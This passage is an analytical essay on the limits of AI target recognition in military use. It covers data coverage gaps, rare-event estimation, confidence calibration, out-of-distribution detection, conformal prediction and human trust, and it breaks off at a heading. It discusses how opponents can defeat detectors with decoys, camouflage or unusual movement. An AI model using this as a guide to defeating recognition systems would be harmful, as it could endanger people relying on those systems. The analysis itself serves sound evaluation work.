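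Koopman goes further and argues that any mistake by a driverless car, equipment faults aside, shows by definition that its training lacked something. That seems too strong. A blurred patch that could equally be a launcher or a lorry stays ambiguous however many examples engineers collect, so a program can misidentify it even without a gap in the training data.

### Ten factors, five levels

If engineers describe an operating domain by ten factors, such as sensor angle, light, cloud, ground cover and type of vehicle, and divide each into five levels, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, without a break, would take more than 18 years. Three more factors with five levels each would raise the number to 1.2 billion. The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, then adds terrain, bystanders, opponents and friendly forces, and puts the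 total at "billions to trillions of combinations".

Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of levels. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of levels, for a total of 1,125. A single test sets all ten factors at once, so it covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs. At least 25 tests are necessary, because each test covers only one of the 25 pairs of levels for any two factors, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Testers adopted the method for ordinary software, where many faults appear whenever one or two particular conditions are present.

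Tests that cover every pair of conditions provide little evidence about three conditions at once. A program might find launchers under nets in low sun, under nets in snow, and in snow in low sun, but miss them when all three conditions are present. There are 15,000 triples of levels, and one test covers 120 of them, so 40 tests leave at least 10,200 triples, or 68%, untried. Each pair may also appear in only one test, which can't establish a failure rate. This matters more for learned perception than for ordinary software, because a detector may fail on one image in five under the same conditions rather than on every image. Changing the arrangement of tests also doesn't help with factors that nobody listed.

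The number of combinations makes the problem look worse than it is. Some combinations can't occur, such as snow at 35°C, and models are fitted so that they can answer correctly on inputs that differ from their examples. Engineers therefore don't need all 9,765,625 kinds of picture. The number they need depends on how well accuracy carries over from one combination to its neighbours, which varies a great deal. In the ATRNet-STAR radar tests, a new radar band reduced accuracy far less than steeper angles did. Engineers can probably use large steps between the levels of some factors, but they have to measure to find out which.

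### Estimating the rate of new cases

A log of past encounters can give an idea of how often something new will turn up, even if nobody can say what it will be. Statisticians use an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a unit logs 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, say by vehicle, weather and surroundings together. If $n$ is the number of encounters and $N_1$ the number of types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet in the log is about

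$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

when there are 120 such types. To see why, take one encounter out of the log and check whether the other 9,999 include another of its type. If its type appears only once, they don't, so this encounter would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. Doing the same for every encounter in turn gives 120 that would have been new, out of 10,000. A unit with 200 encounters a day could expect two or three a day of types it has never logged.

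The estimate depends on the encounters being independent draws from one distribution, and on the next encounter coming from that distribution too. Video can easily violate independence. If a drone films one rare truck for ten seconds and the software logs every frame as an encounter, the truck's type appears hundreds of times instead of once. The type then no longer counts towards $N_1$, so the estimate falls even though the log covers no additional types. The second condition fails if the log comes from peacetime exercises and the next encounter is in a war.

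The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the images. If they sort only by vehicle, it may be near zero because hardly any types appear just once. If they treat every image as its own type, it is 100%. A useful sorting separates conditions that affect the program's accuracy, which requires some knowledge of what affects it. Even then, the estimate is only the rate of new types, and the program may handle many of them well.

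### The heavy tail

Developers can try to fill gaps in the data by using the system, collecting examples of what goes wrong, retraining and repeating. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (June 2018) argues that this cycle may never make an autonomous vehicle (AV) safe enough, because rare events may form a heavy tail, in which each kind hardly ever happens but there are so many kinds that together they happen often.

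In slides from the same year, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The last row of the table applies the Good-Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
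| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | far more than a million | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | practically 0% | about 99% |

The second car's engineers have fixed nearly a thousand faults but made it only about 1% safer. They would need about 69 billion miles of driving to halve its rate of surprises. Before the fixes, the two cars had the same number of surprises, so they would look equally safe in a report that gave only the total. A report could distinguish them by also counting the kinds of surprise that appeared only once, because the first car's log has practically none and the second car's has about 990.

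The argument assumes that each fix removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it. If a fix also dealt with a hundred similar kinds, a billion miles would be enough to remove most surprises. The 2018 post suggests generalising from recorded data to whole classes of unusual situation. The argument therefore depends on how much a fix generalises, which the slides don't establish. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" when he applied the idea to real roads.

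By 2026 Koopman was more confident. He writes in his later essay that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all, and that the problem probably won't be solved in the foreseeable future. He adds that fixes sometimes fail even on the kind of edge case that prompted them, citing a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help train cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company, to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is the use of a single network for the whole task, from camera to steering. These are an expert's judgements about an industry that keeps most of its data private, not measurements of the tail.

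### Why military data are thin

A robotaxi company can collect data in the streets where its cars will operate, but an army usually can't photograph an opponent's newest launcher from every side and in every season, and some equipment stays out of sight until a war begins. The Department of Defense tells its testers that data on how opponents would really behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that opponents conceal and mislead. It also warns that companies may refuse to show government testers their data, in which case the seller may know about a gap that the buyer doesn't.

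In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that war itself obstructs the collection of complete, relevant and accurate data. He expects failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The Good-Turing estimate shows how failures can be both, since a unit may know that about 1.2% of encounters will be new without knowing what any of them will be. War also changes the distribution, so the old rate no longer applies. In a UNIDIR statement, Holland Michel also says that autonomous systems are unique in having failures of this kind. This claim is less convincing, because large conventional programs also fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

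People also behave differently in wartime, and some of the behaviour that matters most is rare in any dataset. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, describes an imaginary weapon that holds its fire when it recognises arms raised above the head. People in some places surrender in other ways, and surrender is so uncommon that datasets often contain too few examples of any form of it. The weapon could then attack someone whom the law protects.

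The report distinguishes two ways in which a gap can harm civilians. A system may misidentify people as targets. For instance, if all the groups of armed young men in its training data are fighters, it may classify a hunting party or a celebration with gunfire as fighters too. A system may also fail to detect people at all. A detector trained on images without wheelchair users may miss them, and software that infers the presence of civilians from phone activity may miss people without phones. An officer who relies on either system to estimate civilian harm will underestimate it.

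SIPRI adds that the share of people with disabilities has risen from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in conflict. The shift to conflict can therefore make a gap in the training data affect many more people than it would have when engineers collected the data. However, the 30% covers all disabilities, many of which don't change how a person looks on camera. SIPRI drew its cases from a workshop with 15 experts, interviews and existing literature. The cases describe plausible failures, but they aren't tests of fielded weapons and can't show how often such failures happen.

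SIPRI recommends using data from the intended place of use, including its minorities, dialects and family structures, and the most recent information about the conflict. This would close some gaps, but engineers rarely mention that collecting such data requires surveillance of the local population, and that a closer match requires more of it. When companies build general-purpose models, they may not know where an army will use them.

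### Opponents who look for the gaps

*Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, a Law in Action blog article on Holland Michel's report, notes that soldiers, unlike pedestrians, have a reason to hide from cameras. It adds that a weapon trained on Russian uniforms would be less reliable against Chinese ones. The difference in uniforms is an ordinary gap, which would exist even if Chinese soldiers knew nothing about the weapon. Hiding is worse because the opponent can choose the conditions in which the system has to work.

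In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an informal trial of a detector that engineers had trained on US Marines walking about. The engineers challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. They needed no knowledge of neural networks to find conditions that the training data didn't contain. This is an anecdote about an early system, and engineers could have added somersaults to the training data afterwards.

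An opponent can make a rare condition common. In the example at the start of this section, snowy nets appear in one image in 20,000. If the opponent learns that they work, it may soon put every launcher under one, and a program that found 90% of launchers could find almost none. The program's average performance on past data then gives no assurance, because the opponent picks the conditions where the program does worst.

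Coverage gaps can also cause false reports when an opponent uses decoys. Suppose the opponent adds 100 inflatable launchers to the 1,000 objects in the first launcher example, and the program, which never saw one in training, reports 80 of them as real. Wrong reports rise from 45 to 125 while correct ones stay at 90, so precision falls from 67% to 42%. Sensitivity doesn't change, so a test that measured only how many real launchers the program finds would not reveal the problem.

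### Synthetic images

When real examples are missing, engineers can simulate them. They build a digital model of a launcher, simulate how it would appear to a sensor, and vary the angle, light and background. The National Academies recommend this where real data are scarce or too difficult to collect, and to add new threats to the data quickly.

Radar research gives some reason for optimism. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on simulated radar images of vehicles and tested them on real ones. Differences between the simulated and real images caused serious problems at first, but accuracy exceeded 95% after changes to the training method, including more variation in the images and the use of several networks together. An army might therefore be able to train a detector for a vehicle even if it has no real radar images of it.

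The dataset was unusually favourable, though, because its makers had simulated the same vehicles shown in the real images, from the same angles. Anyone simulating a foreign launcher from a few parade photographs has to guess its materials, the appearance of its far side and the equipment that crews attach in the field. The Department of Defense warns that simulated environments often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare, and says that testers have trouble establishing the credibility of synthetic data. Synthetic images can fill only the gaps that somebody has identified and can model. If the same simulator also supplies the test images, the test will miss any condition that was left out of the simulator.

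### Data from the battlefield

Ukraine has collected more real examples than any peacetime exercise could. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that the system had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the country would let allies train their AI models on its combat data.

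Footage from the war in Ukraine contains things that simulations often leave out, such as smoke, mud, damaged vehicles and real attempts at concealment. It also records how opponents adapt. Russian crews began welding large metal shells onto their tanks to protect them from drones, and pictures of tanks collected before the war would not have shown these shells.

Two million hours of video at 30 frames a second is about 216 billion images, but they show far fewer different situations because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Drone crews also film where they expect to find something, so the footage probably shows quiet villages less often than trenches. A detector then has fewer examples of the ordinary civilian life it must distinguish from military activity. The footage is also hard to label accurately, because a crew that strikes a vehicle at a distance can't always confirm what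 it was or who was inside.

The value of the footage to an ally depends on the intended use. It should help a small drone find Russian armour in fields and woodland much like those of eastern Ukraine. It offers little to a radar satellite or to a navy in the Pacific, whose sensors, surroundings and likely opponents are different. An ally that adds the footage to its own data may have a much larger dataset but still lack coverage of the place where it expects to fight.

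### Retraining in the field

The National Academies regard it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and they describe a cycle for handling them. Equipment has to record what its sensors received and what the model did. Somebody has to notice when the model behaves unexpectedly, label the new examples and retrain the model. Evaluators then have to test the new version under both the old and the new conditions.

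Makers of self-driving cars already do much of this. Some selectively record data when the driver and the software disagree, which leaves less for people to sort. But commercial tools are often designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre, and the National Academies expect that forward units won't have one in a crisis. Those units would need their own computers and people who can retrain and retest models in poor conditions. In 2023 the National Academies knew of no off-the-shelf product that met these requirements, and judged that the US Air Force wasn't prepared for the cycle.

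A model could instead adjust itself during operations without waiting for engineers. The Department of Defense thinks this could help against a fast-changing opponent but could also create new gaps. A vehicle that got stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, including ground it could cross safely. A model that adjusts to its daily work can also lose what it learned about rare situations, because the daily work doesn't reinforce that knowledge. For example, after six months over open desert, it may become worse at recognising surrender.

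Retraining helps most with gaps that recur. It does almost nothing for the second of Koopman's imaginary cars, because 99% of the next surprises are of new kinds. But an opponent who finds a trick that works will probably use it repeatedly, so examples accumulate quickly. Retraining can then close the gap if the new model reaches the units before the opponent changes the trick. Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the failures. People can check a false report of a launcher, but when the program misses a launcher there is no report to check, and the unit may not learn of the launcher until it fires.

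## Confidence scores, and whether a system can tell that it does not know

Recognition errors would do less harm if a program's confidence fell whenever its training data didn't cover the input. People could then check the doubtful reports and rely on the others. The Air Force's missile program gave no such sign when its sensor data changed. Confidence scores often fail to fall on unfamiliar data, partly because of how networks calculate them.

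### How a network produces a confidence score

For each class it knows, a neural network computes a number called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Logits of 4 for a launcher, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a tractor give scores of 84%, 11% and 4%. The program reports the class with the highest score and usually presents that score as its confidence.

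Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and add up to 100%. It has no score for "none of these", so it divides the full 100% among launcher, lorry and tractor even when the picture shows a cow. The scores also depend only on the differences between logits, so any information in the logits' overall level is lost. For example, logits of −4, −6 and −7 give the same 84%, 11% and 4%.

In principle, training should still make the scores meaningful. The average loss is lowest when each score equals the real probability of that label given the image, so a perfectly fitted model would report true probabilities for images from the training distribution. Real networks fall short of this even on such images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce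 the loss further only by raising the scores of answers that are already right. In one of their runs, the test loss got worse even as the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities had become less trustworthy.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means that

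$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a program is calibrated, 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is relative to a particular distribution of images and labels, so a program can be calibrated on images of desert and badly overconfident on images of woodland.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Engineers sort $n$ test outputs into $M$ bins by stated confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

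$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, but three uneven ones are enough to show the calculation. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
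| Above 90% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6, or 7 percentage points. Because this is an average, it doesn't show the 10-point gap in the middle bin. Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap when the risks are high.

A low ECE doesn't make a program useful. If one object in ten is a launcher, a program that answers "not a launcher" with 90% confidence every time has an ECE of zero and never finds a launcher.

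### Temperature scaling

Most networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE of about 4 to 10 points before correction, and in the cases they plotted, the cause was nearly always overconfidence. *Temperature scaling*, the simplest correction they tried and among the best, divides every logit by one number, $T$, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one large network's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

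Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on validation images, which come from the training data, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Guo and colleagues state that this practice assumes training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. Once chosen, $T$ is fixed, so it softens the scores of a familiar launcher and an unfamiliar decoy by the same rule. To choose a new $T$ for new conditions, engineers would need labelled images from those conditions.

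### Confidence under shift and far from the data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several ways of producing confidence scores on artificially damaged photographs, including those of ImageNet-C. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, whatever the method. On ImageNet, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the damaged sets was 10.2 points for an uncorrected network and 7.2 with temperature scaling. On data about clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

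The best method overall was an *ensemble*, which averaged the scores of ten networks trained from different random starting points. When the networks disagree about an image, averaging lowers the top score. The ensemble's median ECE on damaged ImageNet photographs was only 3.2 points, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. So training data limit the quality of confidence scores, but some methods still do better than others. Damaged photographs still show objects of known classes, however, and on images from an entirely different dataset, most of the methods gave high confidence scores in at least one experiment.

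In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem that explains why extreme inputs can produce extreme confidence. It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. An input that keeps moving away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, one class's logit almost always grows faster than all the others, and its softmax score approaches 100%.

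Suppose a classifier with two classes starts with equal logits, and the gap between them grows by 1 with each step away from the training data. Its confidence is 73% after one step, 99.3% after five and 99.995% after ten. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ only doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given confidence.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data. Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs with images anyway. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, had an average confidence of 80% when classifying pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

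Hein and colleagues then trained the network to have low confidence on random noise and on the worst variations of it they could find. Average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class of a certain form stops confidence from growing without limit far from the training data. A good decoy or an unfamiliar kind of lorry isn't far from that data, so these remedies do little for the most relevant cases.

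### Current vision and language models

Results for newer vision models are better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on, and that they become better calibrated or only slightly overconfident when the images differ from the training data. Older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident under the same change.

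Part of the improvement could come from the newer models being underconfident to begin with. Suppose a model's confidence is 80% and it is right 88% of the time. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 79% and its confidence doesn't change, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, even though confidence didn't fall with accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models also moved less towards overconfidence. Still, a lower ECE after a shift doesn't prove that confidence fell when it should have. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) still describes overconfidence on shifted images as a significant challenge, and traces it largely to networks' use of fine visual detail that changes with weather, light and sensors.

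Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". This figure is generated text, not a softmax score, and researchers have to test it separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did so with multiple-choice questions and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. The benchmark is small, and one tester is a weak standard for human performance.

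Other tasks give much worse results. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so the score mostly reflected which model had answered. The paper cites a possible cause from Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to imitate examples tends to preserve calibration, while training them to earn rewards makes them overconfident.

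Open conjectures are about as close as a language model gets to a task that its training data can't have answered. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but its probabilities were of some use for ranking the conjectures, because it tended to give higher ones to those it settled. The study left out problems that the model rated below 50%, so it can't show whether the model was too pessimistic about those.

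None of these studies tests military images or targeting. Together they suggest that good calibration on one task says little about calibration on another.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a separate test for whether an input is out-of-distribution instead of correcting the confidence score. The test gives each input a familiarity score and flags inputs that score below a threshold. One common choice is the highest softmax score. Another is based on the distance between the new input and the training inputs, measured in the network's internal *features*, the numbers it computes just before the logits.

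Researchers usually report two figures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without an alarm when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector's FPR@95 is 60%. Its alarm catches 40 of the unfamiliar inputs and misses 60. It also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, only about 7% of alarms are correct.

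In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, some method's error approaches the best its family of models can achieve, for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs under consideration. If every possible distribution is considered, the task is not learnable for any nontrivial family of models.

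The proof turns on overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 10% of unfamiliar ones are blurred patches that nobody could tell apart, while all other images are easy to classify. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar. If $\alpha$ is small, the best rule treats blurred patches as familiar, and if it is large, the best rule treats them as unfamiliar. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they can't reveal which rule is better. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires the lowest achievable error $R$ to satisfy

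$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $h$ is a rule, and "in" and "out" stand for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because one rule makes no errors on familiar images and another makes none on unfamiliar ones. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the left-hand side is 5%, so the condition fails.

Even without the overlap, the task can remain unlearnable for model families of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. But Fang and colleagues also prove that it can be learned in some cases, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorems to the AUROC.

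Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from case to case. This improves the theory but helps users less, because someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

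Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a high softmax score shows only that the network strongly favours one known class, and that a short distance shows only that the input has familiar features. Neither shows that the input came from the training distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, its features for the two were nearly the same, and the distance method had an AUROC of 54%. When ImageNet was the familiar data, methods based on the logits missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks.

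Li and colleagues also tried common fixes. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines and to put anything else in an extra class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar examples cut its accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. Larger models did better, but even with the largest model's features, any detection method would have more than 5% error in separating ImageNet from a difficult set of new classes.

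The argument shows that these alarms can't be reliable in general, but the phrase "wrong question" overstates the practical problem. An officer needs to know whether the answer is likely to be wrong, not whether the picture came from the training distribution. If a launcher appears in new light and the program still recognises it, an alarm is a nuisance. Doubt between known classes is useful evidence of a likely error, but it doesn't help with an object that belongs to none of those classes yet looks very much like one.

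### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers something that softmax doesn't, a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. The program returns a set of labels instead of one, and engineers choose how often the set may leave out the correct label. In the simplest version they take the following steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
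2. For each example, calculate $s_i$, which is 1 minus the score that the model gives to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest $s_i$ as the cutoff $q$.
4. For each new image, return every label whose score is at least $1 - q$.

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. If this is 0.8, the program returns every label that scores at least 20%. The earlier patch, with 84% for launcher, gets the set {launcher}. A patch with 55% for launcher, 30% for lorry and 15% for tractor gets {launcher, lorry}. If $C(X)$ is the set for a new image $X$, the guarantee is

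$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The proof requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's value of $s$ is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90. Whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. A poor model makes the sets larger and less informative, but the guarantee still holds.

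Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose a program using a new sensor always gives its first choice a score of 90% but is right only 25% of the time. The other labels share the remaining 10%, so none reaches the 20% cutoff. Every set therefore contains only the first choice, and 25% of the sets include the correct label instead of the guaranteed 90%. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to examples that are more common in the new conditions. They need to know how much more common those examples are, and weighting cannot help if the set-aside examples include none like those in the new conditions.

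Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over cases. If nine tenths of images show desert and one tenth show woodland, sets can meet a 90% guarantee while being right 95% of the time over desert and 45% over woodland. Engineers can calculate a separate cutoff for a group such as woodland, but only if they have thought of the group and have examples of it. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single label, which are the ones an officer is most likely to act on. If half the sets contain two labels and are right 99% of the time, the overall guarantee still holds when the other half contain one label and are right only 81% of the time.

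### Declining to answer

A program can also abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, either passing the case to a person or doing nothing. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers but leaves more cases unanswered. The table uses the 1,000 outputs from the calibration example. The last column assumes that, after a shift, the program's confidence scores stay the same but it is right 40%, 45% and 50% of the time in the three bins.

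| The program answers if its confidence is | Share answered | Wrong answers, familiar conditions | Wrong answers, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 23% | 54% |
| 70% or more | 80% | 17.5% | 52% |
| Above 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Under familiar conditions, leaving half the cases unanswered cuts the error rate by more than half. After the shift, it makes hardly any difference.

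Abstention can work even when confidence scores are poorly calibrated, as long as the scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that was 99% confident whenever it was right and 95% confident whenever it was wrong would be badly calibrated if it was often wrong, but abstaining below 97% would remove every error. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if a program reports 90% for everything. Khaitan and colleagues found inflated scores that still ranked cases in a partly useful way, so abstention could prevent some of the errors.

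Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to classify DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested ranking by confidence with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. An ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

The unanswered cases can also be concentrated in one place. If nine tenths of the cases are over desert, a program that answers 88% of those and 8% of the cases over woodland answers 80% overall, but it is almost useless to a unit in woodland. Somebody has to examine the cases the program leaves unanswered, because any of them may be a launcher about to fire.

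### Whether the warning fails along with the model

Sceptics turn a weakness shared by these methods into a general argument, which begins with the claim that every warning signal comes from data. This is true of the methods above. Training determines the softmax scores, validation images the temperature, and set-aside examples the conformal cutoff. Engineers also choose thresholds for alarms and abstention by testing them on data.

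By this argument, anything fitted to data is dependable only in conditions like those data. A warning signal may still work in new conditions, as ensembles partly did on damaged photographs. Its task is easier than the classifier's, since it only has to detect that something is unusual. But nobody can assume that it will work in new conditions without testing it there.

A model's warning signal tends to be least dependable in the conditions where it is most needed. This is true of errors caused by gaps in the training data, but not of every error, since confidence scores often handle ambiguous images of familiar things well. When the signal uses the model's own features, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs, one gap can make both the prediction and the signal unreliable.

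A learned warning can therefore fail when the model does, though it won't necessarily. Adding a second learned warning to monitor the first doesn't remove the problem if both depend on the same data.

An obvious remedy is to get the warning from a source other than the network. Guo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence, and Hein and colleagues mention redundant sensors or a doctor's check. Both papers raise the idea only in passing, and in both, low confidence triggers the other source. A network that is wrong with high confidence would never trigger it, so an independent check has to run all the time.

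Some checks need hardly any data. An aircraft's instruments measure how steeply its sensor looks down, so software can reject images taken at angles outside the range in the training data without examining the images themselves. Such a rule would probably have flagged the change in the Air Force's experiment. Software can also use size: if radar shows that an object is 3 metres long, it isn't a 12-metre launcher. Engineers still need to know the launcher's length, but that length is the same in snow, in woodland and in a country that the training data don't cover.

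The benefit of a second source depends on how often both sources fail together. Suppose that in a new place a detector misclassifies 20% of civilian lorries as launchers, and a thermal sensor misclassifies 10%. Both will be wrong on 2% of lorries if their errors are independent, but on 10% if the detector also misclassifies every lorry that the thermal sensor does. Using different sensors doesn't ensure independent errors when each feeds a network trained on vehicles from the same site. An opponent can also try to fool both at once, for instance by putting a heater in an inflatable launcher.

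Physical checks therefore answer the sceptical argument for conditions that engineers can name and measure, but they don't cover factors that nobody listed. A check on length can't distinguish a launcher from the many civilian lorries that are just as long, and no measurement of size, heat or angle can show that a captured tank has changed sides.

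## Trust and reliance: why people find it hard to trust the right outputs

An officer who receives a launcher report can act on it, check it or ignore it. The officer can choose wrongly even when the detector is good, and a poor detector does little harm if people know when to disregard it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does its job.

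People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. An officer may rely on a detector despite distrusting it, because no other information will arrive in time. Another may trust the detector but hold back because the rules require a second source.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley define misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as neglecting automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. In the earlier example of a detector in open country, only 9% of the detector's reports were correct. An officer who dismissed every report would be right about 91% of them, but would miss all 95 launchers the detector had found.

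Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how dependable the system is in the current conditions. Lee and See add that trust needs to be specific, differing between functions and situations. The earlier program that does much worse over woodland than over desert makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, 41 of them among the 100 answers over woodland. An officer who has time to check 100 answers but knows only the program's average accuracy can do no better than pick them at random and will find about five errors, while one who knows about the woodland problem can check the woodland answers and find 41.

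### Whether a good record justifies belief

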